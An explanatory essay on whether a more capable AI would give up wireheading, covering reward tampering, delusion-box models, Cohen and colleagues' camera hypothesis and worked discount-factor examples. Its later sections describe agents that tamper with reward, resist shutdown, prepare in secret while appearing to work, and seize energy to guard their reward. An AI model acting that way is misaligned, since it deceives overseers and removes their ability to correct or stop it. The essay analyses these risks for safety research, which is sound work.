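# Whether a more capable AI would give up stimulating its own reward signal

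## What does it mean for an AI to stimulate its own reward signal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. Designers choose the reward so that the system gets a high total by behaving as they want. But sometimes the system can produce the number directly, without the behaviour. Researchers call this self-stimulation or wireheading, and they disagree about whether a very capable AI would do it and, if it did, whether it would stop.

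Suppose the designers of an office cleaning robot give it one point for every item it puts in the bin. A sensor under the lid detects each falling item and adds one to a counter, and a small program passes any rise in the counter to the robot as reward. The robot collects paper and cups for some weeks. Then its gripper accidentally brushes the sensor, and the counter goes up by one although no litter has moved. The robot's learning software treats that point the same as any other. If the robot goes on to tap the sensor all day, it will get a high score while the office stays dirty.

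### Reward, return and policy

In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in response. The robot and its software together are one agent. After each action, the agent receives its reward signal, the number that its training or planning uses to measure success. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Two simple policies are "carry the nearest cup to the bin" and "stand at the bin and tap the sensor".

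Policies differ in what they earn over time, so the usual yardstick is the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ...

Here r0 is the reward for the present step, r1 the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the robot can either bin one item now, for 1 point, or fetch a crate that will bring in 100 points fifty steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the crate is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 points, which is less than the single item. With γ = 0.99, the crate is worth about 60 points. A reward of 1 point at every step, continuing forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. This total roughly measures the agent's planning horizon, or how far ahead it plans, which grows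 as γ approaches 1.

The policy with the highest return is the global optimum. In most realistic settings nobody can compute it, so a learning algorithm has to approach it from experience. Typically the algorithm makes actions that led to high returns a little more likely, lets the agent act again, and repeats this many thousands of times. It can only learn about actions the agent tries, so designers build in some exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries an action that doesn't currently look best in order to learn what it leads to. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Exploration of this kind could have led to the brush against the sensor.

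A robot that learns by small steps can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would earn more reward. For example, the robot might settle into patrolling one corridor, where it finds a few cups an hour. If it turns back a little earlier or walks a little further, it finds fewer. There is a storeroom full of rubbish behind a closed door at the other end of the building, but to collect it the robot would have to open the door, cross the room and find a new way back to the bin, and none of these changes would increase its reward by itself.

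A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses its actions to make its reward signal as large as possible over time. The globally optimal policy is how a perfect reward maximiser would behave. Training may produce a policy that falls far short of this optimum, and a policy can earn plenty of reward without aiming to earn it.

### Self-stimulation, reward tampering and specification gaming

The cleaning robot could also cheat by repeatedly emptying the bin onto the floor and putting the same items back. Its designers would be just as unhappy, but in this case the counter would be accurate, because every item really would fall past the sensor. The fault is in the rule, which rewards the robot for binning items when the designers wanted a clean floor.

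In specification gaming, an agent earns reward through an unintended solution while the reward process stays intact. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, so they added a reward for hitting green blocks on the course. The boat went in circles instead, hitting the same blocks again and again.

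In self-stimulation, an agent produces the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. This is also called "wireheading", a name that comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, illustrates wireheading with an imagined counter in the agent's head that measures how satisfied the agent is. Wireheading happens when something raises the counter directly while the agent's goals remain unmet.

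An agent does this by changing the process that computes or delivers its reward, which is called reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, break that process into parts. There is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number, a mechanism that collects the information, and sometimes a way for users to correct the program later. An agent can interfere with any of these. The cleaning robot feeds the program false information when it taps the sensor. If it rewrote the program to report a thousand points per step, it would be tampering with the reward function itself. And if the manufacturer sends corrections over a wireless link, a clever enough robot might forge one.

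In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) consider a language model that writes summaries and is rewarded according to a measure of their quality. The model can raise its reward by writing better summaries. If it also influences the measurement, for instance by grading its own work, it can raise its reward by reporting higher grades. Africa and Ting note that designers can address specification gaming by stating more carefully what they want, whereas preventing wireheading requires a set-up in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it.

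The field has no settled vocabulary, and "reward hacking" can refer to both kinds of behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential list of research problems, uses the term for any clever solution that maximises the formal objective against the designer's intent. It treats wireheading as one variety, as when an agent that plays a board game tampers with the sensor that counts the score. Krakovna and colleagues similarly treat reward tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, while Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the "gaming" of a reward function from reward tampering. More recently, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes "farming" from "wireheading". Farming is the exploitation of a rewarding cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again because each pick-up earns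 reward, and wireheading is interference with the agent's own reward channel.

Some cases are borderline wherever one draws the line between exploiting a rule and tampering with the reward signal. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. This could be described as exploiting a badly chosen rule, or as tampering, since the robot has cut off the information from which the program computes its reward. The label matters little in such a case, but the distinction matters in the debate about capable agents. An agent that exploits a rule still has to act on the world to earn reward, while an agent with full control of its own reward counter does not, and the arguments about whether the second agent would ever stop depend mostly on that difference.

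### Three readings of the claim

Some people claim that self-stimulation is a trap for simple agents, and that a capable agent with a long planning horizon would leave the trap or never enter it. The claim takes several forms, and it was already common when Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, called the problem unsolved "despite opinion of many that such machines will choose not to wirehead". It is hard to assess because "leave the trap" can mean at least three different things, and in each case an observer might see the cleaning robot take its gripper off the sensor and roll away.

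One reading, the values reading, is that the robot leaves the sensor because it values something other than reward. It has a world-directed goal, which is a goal about how things are outside the agent, such as a clean floor. Tapping the sensor raises the counter but doesn't clean the floor, so it wastes time. The robot would have no reason to come back to the sensor later, even if nobody were watching and tapping were perfectly safe. It would have started tapping only by accident or as an experiment.

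On the protection reading, which is much less comforting, the robot cares only about the signal. It foresees that a technician will repair the sensor in the morning, so it pauses its self-stimulation to lock the door or secure its power supply, which lets it continue afterwards. AISafety.info points out that a wireheaded AI could be harmless if it stopped doing anything, but dangerous if it were powerful and acted to keep people from ending its wireheading. The scenarios that Yampolskiy lists from other people's discussions include an extreme version, in which a machine subdues or kills people because they might interfere with its reward.

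On the escape reading, an AI gives up self-stimulation when it finds something that earns more reward. Suppose each tap on the sensor takes a minute and earns one point, while the storeroom would yield five points a minute indefinitely. Tapping is then a local optimum, and a robot that finds the storeroom will give up the sensor for the same reason it took it up. Yampolskiy describes the corresponding failure, in which a system discovers a simple action with an immediate reward and repeats it endlessly, stuck at a local maximum. This reading applies only where self-stimulation earns less than some alternative. Even then, the robot may not clean the office, since the better policy might be a more efficient form of self-stimulation, such as writing a large number straight into the counter.

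Evidence for one reading is therefore weak evidence for the others. An experiment in which an agent abandons a poor source of reward for a richer one supports the escape reading, but it is not evidence that the agent cares about anything besides reward. To distinguish the values reading from the protection reading, it would help to know what the agent does once its access to the signal is secure.

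### What "more capable" can mean

The term "more capable" is just as loose. Everitt and colleagues give examples of growing capability, such as getting better at making plans and predicting what would happen in new and complex environments. But "capability" can refer to at least four different abilities or properties, and an agent can have more of one without having more of the others.

A world model is an agent's internal picture of how things work and what its actions will lead to. With a more accurate one, the cleaning robot can tell the counter from the floor, which it must do to prefer one to the other. It can also work out where the counter is and how to change it.

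A longer planning horizon is a separate property. It corresponds to a discount factor closer to 1 in the formula for the return, and designers often set this number themselves. An agent with a short horizon can still be very clever about the next ten steps. Lengthening the horizon gives more weight to the technician who comes tomorrow and to the storeroom an hour away, but it doesn't change what the agent counts as success.

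Better search and exploration help an agent discover policies far from its current one, which is the ability that matters most for escaping a local optimum. But a robot that explores more widely is also more likely to brush against the sensor in the first place.

Finally, an agent may become able to modify its own software or hardware. That could let it change its reward register directly, without going through a sensor. An agent that already has a world-directed goal could use the same ability to protect that goal from later corruption.

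The AI Alignment Forum post *Superintelligence and wireheading* considers which part of an AI is supposed to be superintelligent. It divides an imaginary agent into parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict outcomes, assign values and make the final decision. Better predictions might make the agent more effective at its intended goal. But if the part that makes decisions became very good at getting high ratings from the part that assigns values, it might choose actions that distort those ratings. The division is only illustrative, but it shows why "smarter" is too imprecise a word here, since the effect may depend on which part improves.

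### Who has held which view

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) expects capable agents to avoid self-stimulation because their goals are about the world. Tomasik (2014) makes a similar argument, which he calls speculative. Neither says that intelligence alone is enough. Omohundro grants that a chess robot told to maximize its register of wins could just increase the register.

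The opposing view is that agents that maximise reward have an incentive to stimulate their own reward signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that such agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to the rats and their lever. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, hold that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and they propose a different design to remove it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

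These positions are compatible because they describe agents with different aims. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of agent a given training method will produce, and how foresight affects an agent that seeks the reward signal.

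## Is self-stimulation the best policy for a reward maximiser?

In theory, self-stimulation can be the best policy for an agent that only maximises reward. If the reward for one step can't exceed some maximum R, then no policy can have a return above R/(1 − γ), the discounted total of receiving R at every step forever. An agent that sets its reward signal to R and keeps it there reaches this ceiling, and doing the intended task can at best equal it. Self-stimulation is then a global optimum, so a more capable agent won't find a better policy. Amodei and colleagues expect that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

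The argument holds only if the agent can take full control of its reward and keep that control. It also depends on how the reward works. Metoyer observes that exploiting the reward channel is the optimal or dominant behaviour in most earlier work, but describes a capped reward, modelled on satiation, under which an agent that abandons its task does worse than it could. This exception comes from the design of the reward and would hold for an agent of any intelligence.

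### The delusion box

The best-known formal version of the argument uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any that its experience contradicts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over its planning horizon. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying theoretical limits because any odd behaviour must come from its aim, not a lack of skill. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) recounts in a wiki entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it through that channel.

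Ring and Orseau modelled a similar idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, and everything the agent observes passes through it. At each step, the agent sends the box a program to apply to its observations. The initial program leaves them unchanged. The agent can also act on the world as usual. Ring and Orseau ask which of four kinds of agent, all built like AIXI but with different measures of success, would use the box to deceive themselves.

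The reinforcement-learning agent measures success by its reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having a working box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects per step if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward in any world that has no box. The first amount is larger once

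P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step without the box will therefore switch to it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure. The threshold rises with the reward available without the box, but it stays below certainty as long as that reward is below the maximum. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary.

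The goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when it achieves a fixed goal, and the credit halves with every step of delay. It also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of what it observes. Suppose the agent could see a finished job after ten steps of real work, or pass the same test with three forged observations. Forging is then worth 2⁷, or 128, times as much as working, so even a 1% chance that the box exists makes forging the better choice. This agent doesn't have a world-directed goal in the sense of the previous section, since its goal concerns only its own observations. Hibbard proposes to avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's model of its environment instead.

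The prediction-seeking agent succeeds whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to output something predictable and blocks out the complicated world, which it might predict wrongly.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It succeeds by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and observations it has written itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent will not consistently use the box, and conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general AI. But in a test reported in *AIXIjs*, two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent that look for unpredictable observations kept watching a source of random noise instead of exploring. Another kind, which measures learning differently, explored normally.

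Ring and Orseau compare the box to human drug use, but note that the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only the reward in its observations, so it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer receive that information.

### When the agent can be destroyed

In this first model nothing can harm the agent, so it loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then consider a world that contains the agent's own code and can overwrite it. For comparison they define a survival agent, which succeeds at each step only if its code is still the original.

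They consider a simplified case in which the agent's code is either the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. While the original code is running, the agent can have the box deliver a reward of 1 at every step, but if the simpleton takes over, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also the survival agent's measure of success, so the two agents have the same best policy. Once the box is delivering the reward, the agent only has to prevent changes to its code.

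This is the protection reading of the previous section in mathematical form, but the equivalence is exact only in the simplified case and for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour, and they present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

A survival agent sometimes has reason to be cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the survival agent never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

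The other agents face different choices once they can die. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal without the box. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about dangers, but every new piece of information risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it has to keep learning as well as survive.

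### A chess player and a gridworld

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the incentive with a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win because it has no other way to get the reward, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward. In this example, greater capability leads the agent to self-stimulation, contrary to the claim that only simple agents do this.

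Their model distinguishes the inner reward, which a referee assigns to the state of the board, from the observed reward that reaches the agent. The two are equal unless the agent has altered its sensors. A reinforcement-learning agent values an action a by the observed reward it expects:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

Here s is a possible resulting state of the world, including the sensors, r is a possible observed reward, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A utility agent values the states themselves, by a function u:

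V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Suppose that a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, and that honest play wins with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The agent could instead alter its sensors to show a win, which would work with probability 0.9 but would certainly lose the game. The expected observed reward is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the reinforcement-learning agent alters its sensors. The utility agent values the same action at −1, because its formula does not include the sensors. Everitt and Hutter compare this choice to deciding whether to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which offers pleasant delusions but makes its occupant useless to the real world, and which only the reinforcement-learning agent would enter.

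Telling an agent that reward is only evidence of something else does not by itself stop it from stimulating its own reward signal. Everitt and Hutter define an agent that uses reward to learn an unknown utility function, which it then tries to satisfy. They prove that, without further restrictions, this agent values every action exactly as the reinforcement-learning agent does. It treats a sensor stuck at 1 as evidence that the present state is excellent. They propose allowing an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe afterwards match the rewards that its beliefs about the utility function would lead it to expect. A chess-playing agent about to fix its sensor at 1 is certain that it will see a 1, but its beliefs about chess make a 1 much less likely, so the rule excludes the action. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify those beliefs robustly.

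John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* illustrates the optimality argument with a small simulation. The agent, a scaled-down variant of AIXI, moves around a grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its own sensors, after which every observation carries the largest reward the program allows, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the modification tile is within six steps, then goes straight to that tile. After the modification, every action brings the same reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

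The simulation demonstrates the argument more than it tests it. The agent heads for the tile before it has stepped on it, so its model of the world must already predict what the tile does. A planner that could look further ahead would have changed course sooner. But the simulation can't show how an agent would come to predict the tile's effect if nobody had built that prediction in.

### How an agent could learn that tampering pays

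An agent in training has usually never tampered with its reward, so it isn't obvious why it would expect tampering to work. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) addresses this question. Cohen explains the paper's main example in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The box is always right, which removes the usual worry about a badly chosen reward. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

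The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit. The box hypothesis is that reward follows the number on the box, and therefore the state of the world. The camera hypothesis is that reward follows the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent than the camera. If nobody has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so both hypotheses explain every past reward equally well, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. More generally, Cohen and colleagues write that an agent may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

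The designers might try to teach the agent the difference by holding a false number in front of the camera a few times and pressing a button to tell it that these rewards do not count. But the new data also fit a slightly longer camera hypothesis, that reward follows what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen says designers might be able to complicate the camera hypothesis so much that the agent would not consider it, and would like researchers to look into this.

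However, the agent can test the box hypothesis by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The learning algorithm treats whatever arrives through the camera as reward, so the agent will receive the number on the paper as its reward, which shows that the box hypothesis is false. The same reasoning applies to the wire that carries the number and the memory cell that stores it.

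In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter described a similar pair of hypotheses, one in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and one in which it depends on the number someone enters at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which weighs its hypotheses by probability, gains from trying self-stimulation to see which hypothesis is right, because it can then adjust its strategy.

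*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an agent might reach the same conclusion by reasoning alone. An agent that understands how its training works could notice that a memory location received a high value every time it succeeded. Given access to that location, it could infer that it only needs to write a high value there to succeed. The report compares this to a grizzly cub that does tricks for fish but, once grown, can take the fish from the trainer's hands. The analogy assumes that a trained AI wants its reward, as a bear wants fish even before anyone trains it, but whether an AI does is disputed.

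### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues state six assumptions. Four imply that an agent would test the camera hypothesis and then act on it. The other two concern whether it could keep control of its reward when people object.

Cohen and his colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what earns points. Critics mostly accept that a capable agent could form the hypothesis that reward comes through the camera, but they object that the agent may not be seeking reward in the first place. Alex Turner makes the general case for this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If Turner is right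 about a particular agent, the experiment has no bearing on what that agent pursues, and the agent may understand the camera perfectly and leave it alone. Cohen replies that an agent is unlikely to accumulate reward far better than any person without trying to. He adds that an agent that has to learn its goal as it acts must treat some observation as evidence of success, and could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

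The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth giving up some reward to get. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by doing its task and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. A one-step test would earn 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and a successful test would let the agent collect 1 at every later step. With N steps to go and no discounting, the expected gain from testing is 0.004N − 0.594. This is negative for five steps, becomes positive at about 150, and reaches about 39 points for 10,000. The example ignores any punishment for tampering. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the assumption of rational planning. This pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. The box hypothesis predicts a poor result from tampering, so the agent never runs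 the test. Cohen expects that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would not produce such an agent by accident.

Another assumption is that the agent has no strong inductive bias against the camera hypothesis, meaning that it doesn't consider the hypothesis far less likely before seeing any evidence. This assumption can easily fail. Cohen thinks it would fail for an agent that has only ever known chess, because "winning earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves the planet Earth and a computer simulating a chessboard. Such an agent would just try to win. The chess player that Everitt and Hutter imagine, by contrast, already has a model of its own sensors. Cohen expects the bias to shrink as agents take on work that requires them to understand cameras and computers anyway, since the camera hypothesis then adds little to what they must model. Where the bias remains,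 the agent keeps pursuing outcomes in the world. Cohen remarks that "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" then describe the same agent.

The agent must also be able to run the experiment without giving up much reward. A chess program can only move pieces, and it is hard to see which sequence of moves would distinguish the two hypotheses. Cohen thinks an agent with a wide choice of actions will usually have a test that sacrifices little reward. The main exception is a myopic agent, which counts only the next few rewards, so even a short test takes up much of that period. If testing would sacrifice too much reward, the agent has good reason to carry on with its task, which has earned reward so far under either hypothesis.

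The remaining two assumptions explain why a tampering agent would be dangerous. The first is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that nobody can find a theoretical reason to rule out, including taking lasting control of its reward. Cohen proposes to make this assumption false by sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and having it maximise only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. It might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved reward, but it would have no reason to arrange anything outside the room. The second assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it is possible to win. Here, the agent would compete with people for energy, which it would use to guard its reward and they want for other purposes.

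If either of these fails, the agent may still hold the camera hypothesis but be unable to gain from it. Cohen argues that an agent too weak to take over would be shut down for doing anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. Good behaviour from such an agent is then weak evidence about its aims, because the agent would keep cleaning whether it wanted a clean office or a high number.

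### Optimal agents and trained agents

All these results assume an agent that maximises reward. Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter, define the agent this way, Aslanides programs this goal into the simulation, and Cohen and colleagues analyse what they call "a formal idealized agent". The argument is strong for such agents, and greater capability makes self-stimulation more likely because it helps them find and keep the best policy. But none of these works shows that training produces such an agent.

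In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar criticism of some related theorems that aim to show that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad distinguishes between what training rewards and what the system learns to optimise, and warns against assuming that a trained model learns only the optimal policy for its reward. A model could score well in training through complex internal processes that such theorems do not describe.

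Turner offers a way to tell, in principle, whether an agent is a "reward optimizer". An agent whose task is to eat pizza is one if it reliably prefers getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward. An agent like AIXI is built to make that choice. Turner's essay is instead about neural networks trained by common methods that strengthen whatever behaviour preceded high reward, without any explicit planning for reward. We can't predict which choice such a network will make just from knowing which policy would earn the most reward.

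## What does a longer planning horizon change?

One popular form of the claim is that an agent stimulates its own reward signal because it plans only a few rewards ahead, and that it would stop if it planned further ahead. We can test this with simple arithmetic for an agent that wants only reward. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent plans, so we can hold its aim and surroundings fixed, raise γ, and see how its best policy changes.

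### A button twenty steps away

Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point per step by working. A button at the far end of the building gives it 10 points per step while the robot holds it down. The robot needs 20 steps to reach the button and earns nothing on the way.

Working forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Going to the button is worth ten times as much, but 20 steps late, which makes γ²⁰ × 10/(1 − γ). The button is therefore the better choice when

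10γ²⁰ > 1,

which holds for γ above about 0.89. With γ = 0.8, work is worth 5 points and the button about 0.6, so the robot keeps cleaning. With γ = 0.99, work is worth 100 points and the button about 818. In this example the short-sighted robot does its job and the far-sighted one stimulates its own reward signal.

Moving the button further away only raises the γ at which the robot starts to prefer it. If the button were 200 steps away, that γ would be about 0.989, and for any finite distance it is below 1.

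The same inequality describes the opposite case. If the robot starts at a button that gives a reward of 1, and work that gives a reward of 10 is twenty steps away, it leaves the button once γ passes 0.89. In this case, a longer horizon does make the robot give up stimulating its reward signal. But a longer horizon favours whichever source yields more reward in the end, and work can never yield more than full control of the reward signal.

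### Leaving the button to secure it

So far nothing could interrupt the robot. Now suppose it is already at the button, and at every step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off permanently. It could spend 50 steps without reward removing this risk, perhaps by locking the door and protecting its power supply, but the risk continues until it finishes.

If the robot presses at once, each future reward counts only if the robot is still running to receive it. Every step of delay therefore multiplies a reward by 0.99 as well as by γ, and pressing at once is worth

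10/(1 − 0.99γ).

If it secures the button first, it has to survive 50 steps without pay, and then collects 10 points per step with no further risk. That is worth

(0.99γ)⁵⁰ × 10/(1 − γ).

The table gives both values for several discount factors. The last column is the value of continuing ordinary work at 1 point per step, assuming nobody switches off a robot that is working.

| Discount factor γ | Press at once | Secure first, then press | Keep working |
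|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 503 | 366 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 910 | 5,750 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 990 | 60,200 | 10,000 |

Securing first becomes the better plan at a γ of about 0.993. With a 1% risk per step, a robot that presses at once lasts about 100 steps on average, so pressing at once is never worth more than 1,000 points, however patient the robot is. A robot with a long horizon would lose most of its possible future to that risk. It has only about a 61% chance of surviving the 50 steps of preparation, but at γ = 0.999 securing first is still clearly better.

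This robot would let go of the button, turn to other things, and after 50 steps go back and press it permanently. Someone watching before it went back might conclude that it had lost interest or come to value something else. The example illustrates the protection reading of the claim with numbers, and it agrees with Ring and Orseau's result that an agent that has a delusion box and can be destroyed behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

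The last column shows one way in which foresight keeps a reward maximiser at work. Above a γ of about 0.9989, safe work is worth more than pressing the button under threat. If people reliably switch off any robot they catch at the button, and the robot can't prevent this, a very patient robot will clean the office. This deterrence fails as soon as the robot can remove the threat, because at the same γ securing the button is worth more than either working or pressing under threat. Making the button harder to secure helps, because if the preparation took 500 steps instead of 50, the robot would need a γ of about 0.99994 before it preferred securing to pressing.

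The robot might also prepare in secret. Suppose it can do its 50 steps of preparation while appearing to work, with no risk and still earning 1 point per step. With γ = 0.999, the value of the whole plan rises from about 5,750 points to about 9,560. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for a similar conclusion without numbers. The mere possibility of tampering with its reward in future, it argues, would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people, since it would have to hide its intentions until it had enough power to tamper safely.

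### The harmless addict

Many people have drawn the opposite conclusion, that an AI able to stimulate its own reward signal would become idle and leave everyone else alone. The best-known version is the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, which says that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "that is harder than hacking its reward function". It has no proof and is called a theorem as a joke. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, an April 2018 post by the blogger Jason Kottke, attributes it to a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’* (Handelman, 2018) gives the same attribution but takes it from Kottke's post, so it is not independent confirmation.

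Kottke presents the tweet as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. As Kottke reads Bach, such an AI would foresee how much work this involved and change itself to stop caring about paperclips. Kottke also points to a precursor in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever enough machine first considers whether it would be easier to do its task or get out of it.

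An online essay also titled *The Lebowski Theorem* sets out the argument more fully, without endorsing it. In its example, an AI that wants to maximise the number of smiles its cameras see could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it could also feed its cameras false pictures, raise the smile counter directly, or bribe someone to change its source code. For any catastrophic plan one can think of, some form of self-stimulation seems faster and more likely to succeed, so an AI capable of carrying out the plan would probably stimulate itself instead.

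This is partly right. In the first worked example, an agent that can reach the button has no reason to take on a long, risky project for the same reward. But "harder" and "bother" suggest a dislike of effort, and one reader of the essay asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. An agent that maximises reward avoids effort only if effort lowers its reward, delays it or puts it at risk. People tire, and a person who has found an easy pleasure may well make no further effort. Designers would have to build a comparable tendency into an AI.

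The essay's weaker step is its inference that an AI that takes the shortcut will then be idle. The essay compares how hard it is to get the maximum reward once by different routes, whereas a far-sighted agent would compare all the reward that would follow from each route. Another reader objects that an AI that openly hacked its reward would be switched off within days, but that if it first built a second AI to look after it, it could stay at maximum reward "until the sun burns out". In that case the first AI would be idle, and all the danger would come from the second.

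### How much protection is enough?

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that no amount of protection is enough for an agent that wants to guard its reward signal. If a locked door were enough, such an agent might be fairly harmless. In an October 2022 article for The Conversation, they return to the agent whose reward is the number its camera sees, and write that it will never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 for the rest of time. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling people might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that less likely. It would therefore compete with people for all of Earth's usable energy to build a fortress around its camera. Cohen and Hutter had already suggested in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that stable self-stimulation could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

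The interviewers on Hear This Idea objected to Cohen that the agent could get nearly the same result by sealing off its surroundings and showing itself pieces of paper. Cohen asked in reply what would happen if a comet came. People feel that spending energy is bad, but it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent that only maximises reward. If the agent can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so.

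The gain in Cohen's example is less than one part in a million. It matters to the agent because its reward is already as high as it can go, so the only improvement left is to reduce the remaining risk. People would lose the energy they need to live, but the agent's calculation doesn't include that loss.

Discounting weakens this argument because a lower γ limits how much reward the agent will give up for protection, but it doesn't limit protection that requires no sacrifice. Suppose the robot at the button, still earning 10 points per step, could cut its risk of shutdown from one in a million per step to one in ten million. With γ = 0.99, the improvement is worth about 0.09 points, so the robot would not let go of the button for even one step to get it. With γ = 0.999999, which corresponds to a horizon of a million steps, the same improvement is worth about 4.1 million points, and the robot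 would give up hundreds of thousands of steps of reward for it. If other machines could do the work while the robot kept pressing, even the robot with γ = 0.99 would gain from the protection.

Cohen accepts that the argument needs a fairly long horizon. Replacing the sum of rewards with their average makes little difference, because the average also improves as the stream of maximal rewards becomes more secure. One interviewer asked whether the agent could instead erase its memory of the times it got less than the maximum. Cohen saw no model of the world that was consistent with the agent's past experience and in which erasing those memories would increase its reward.

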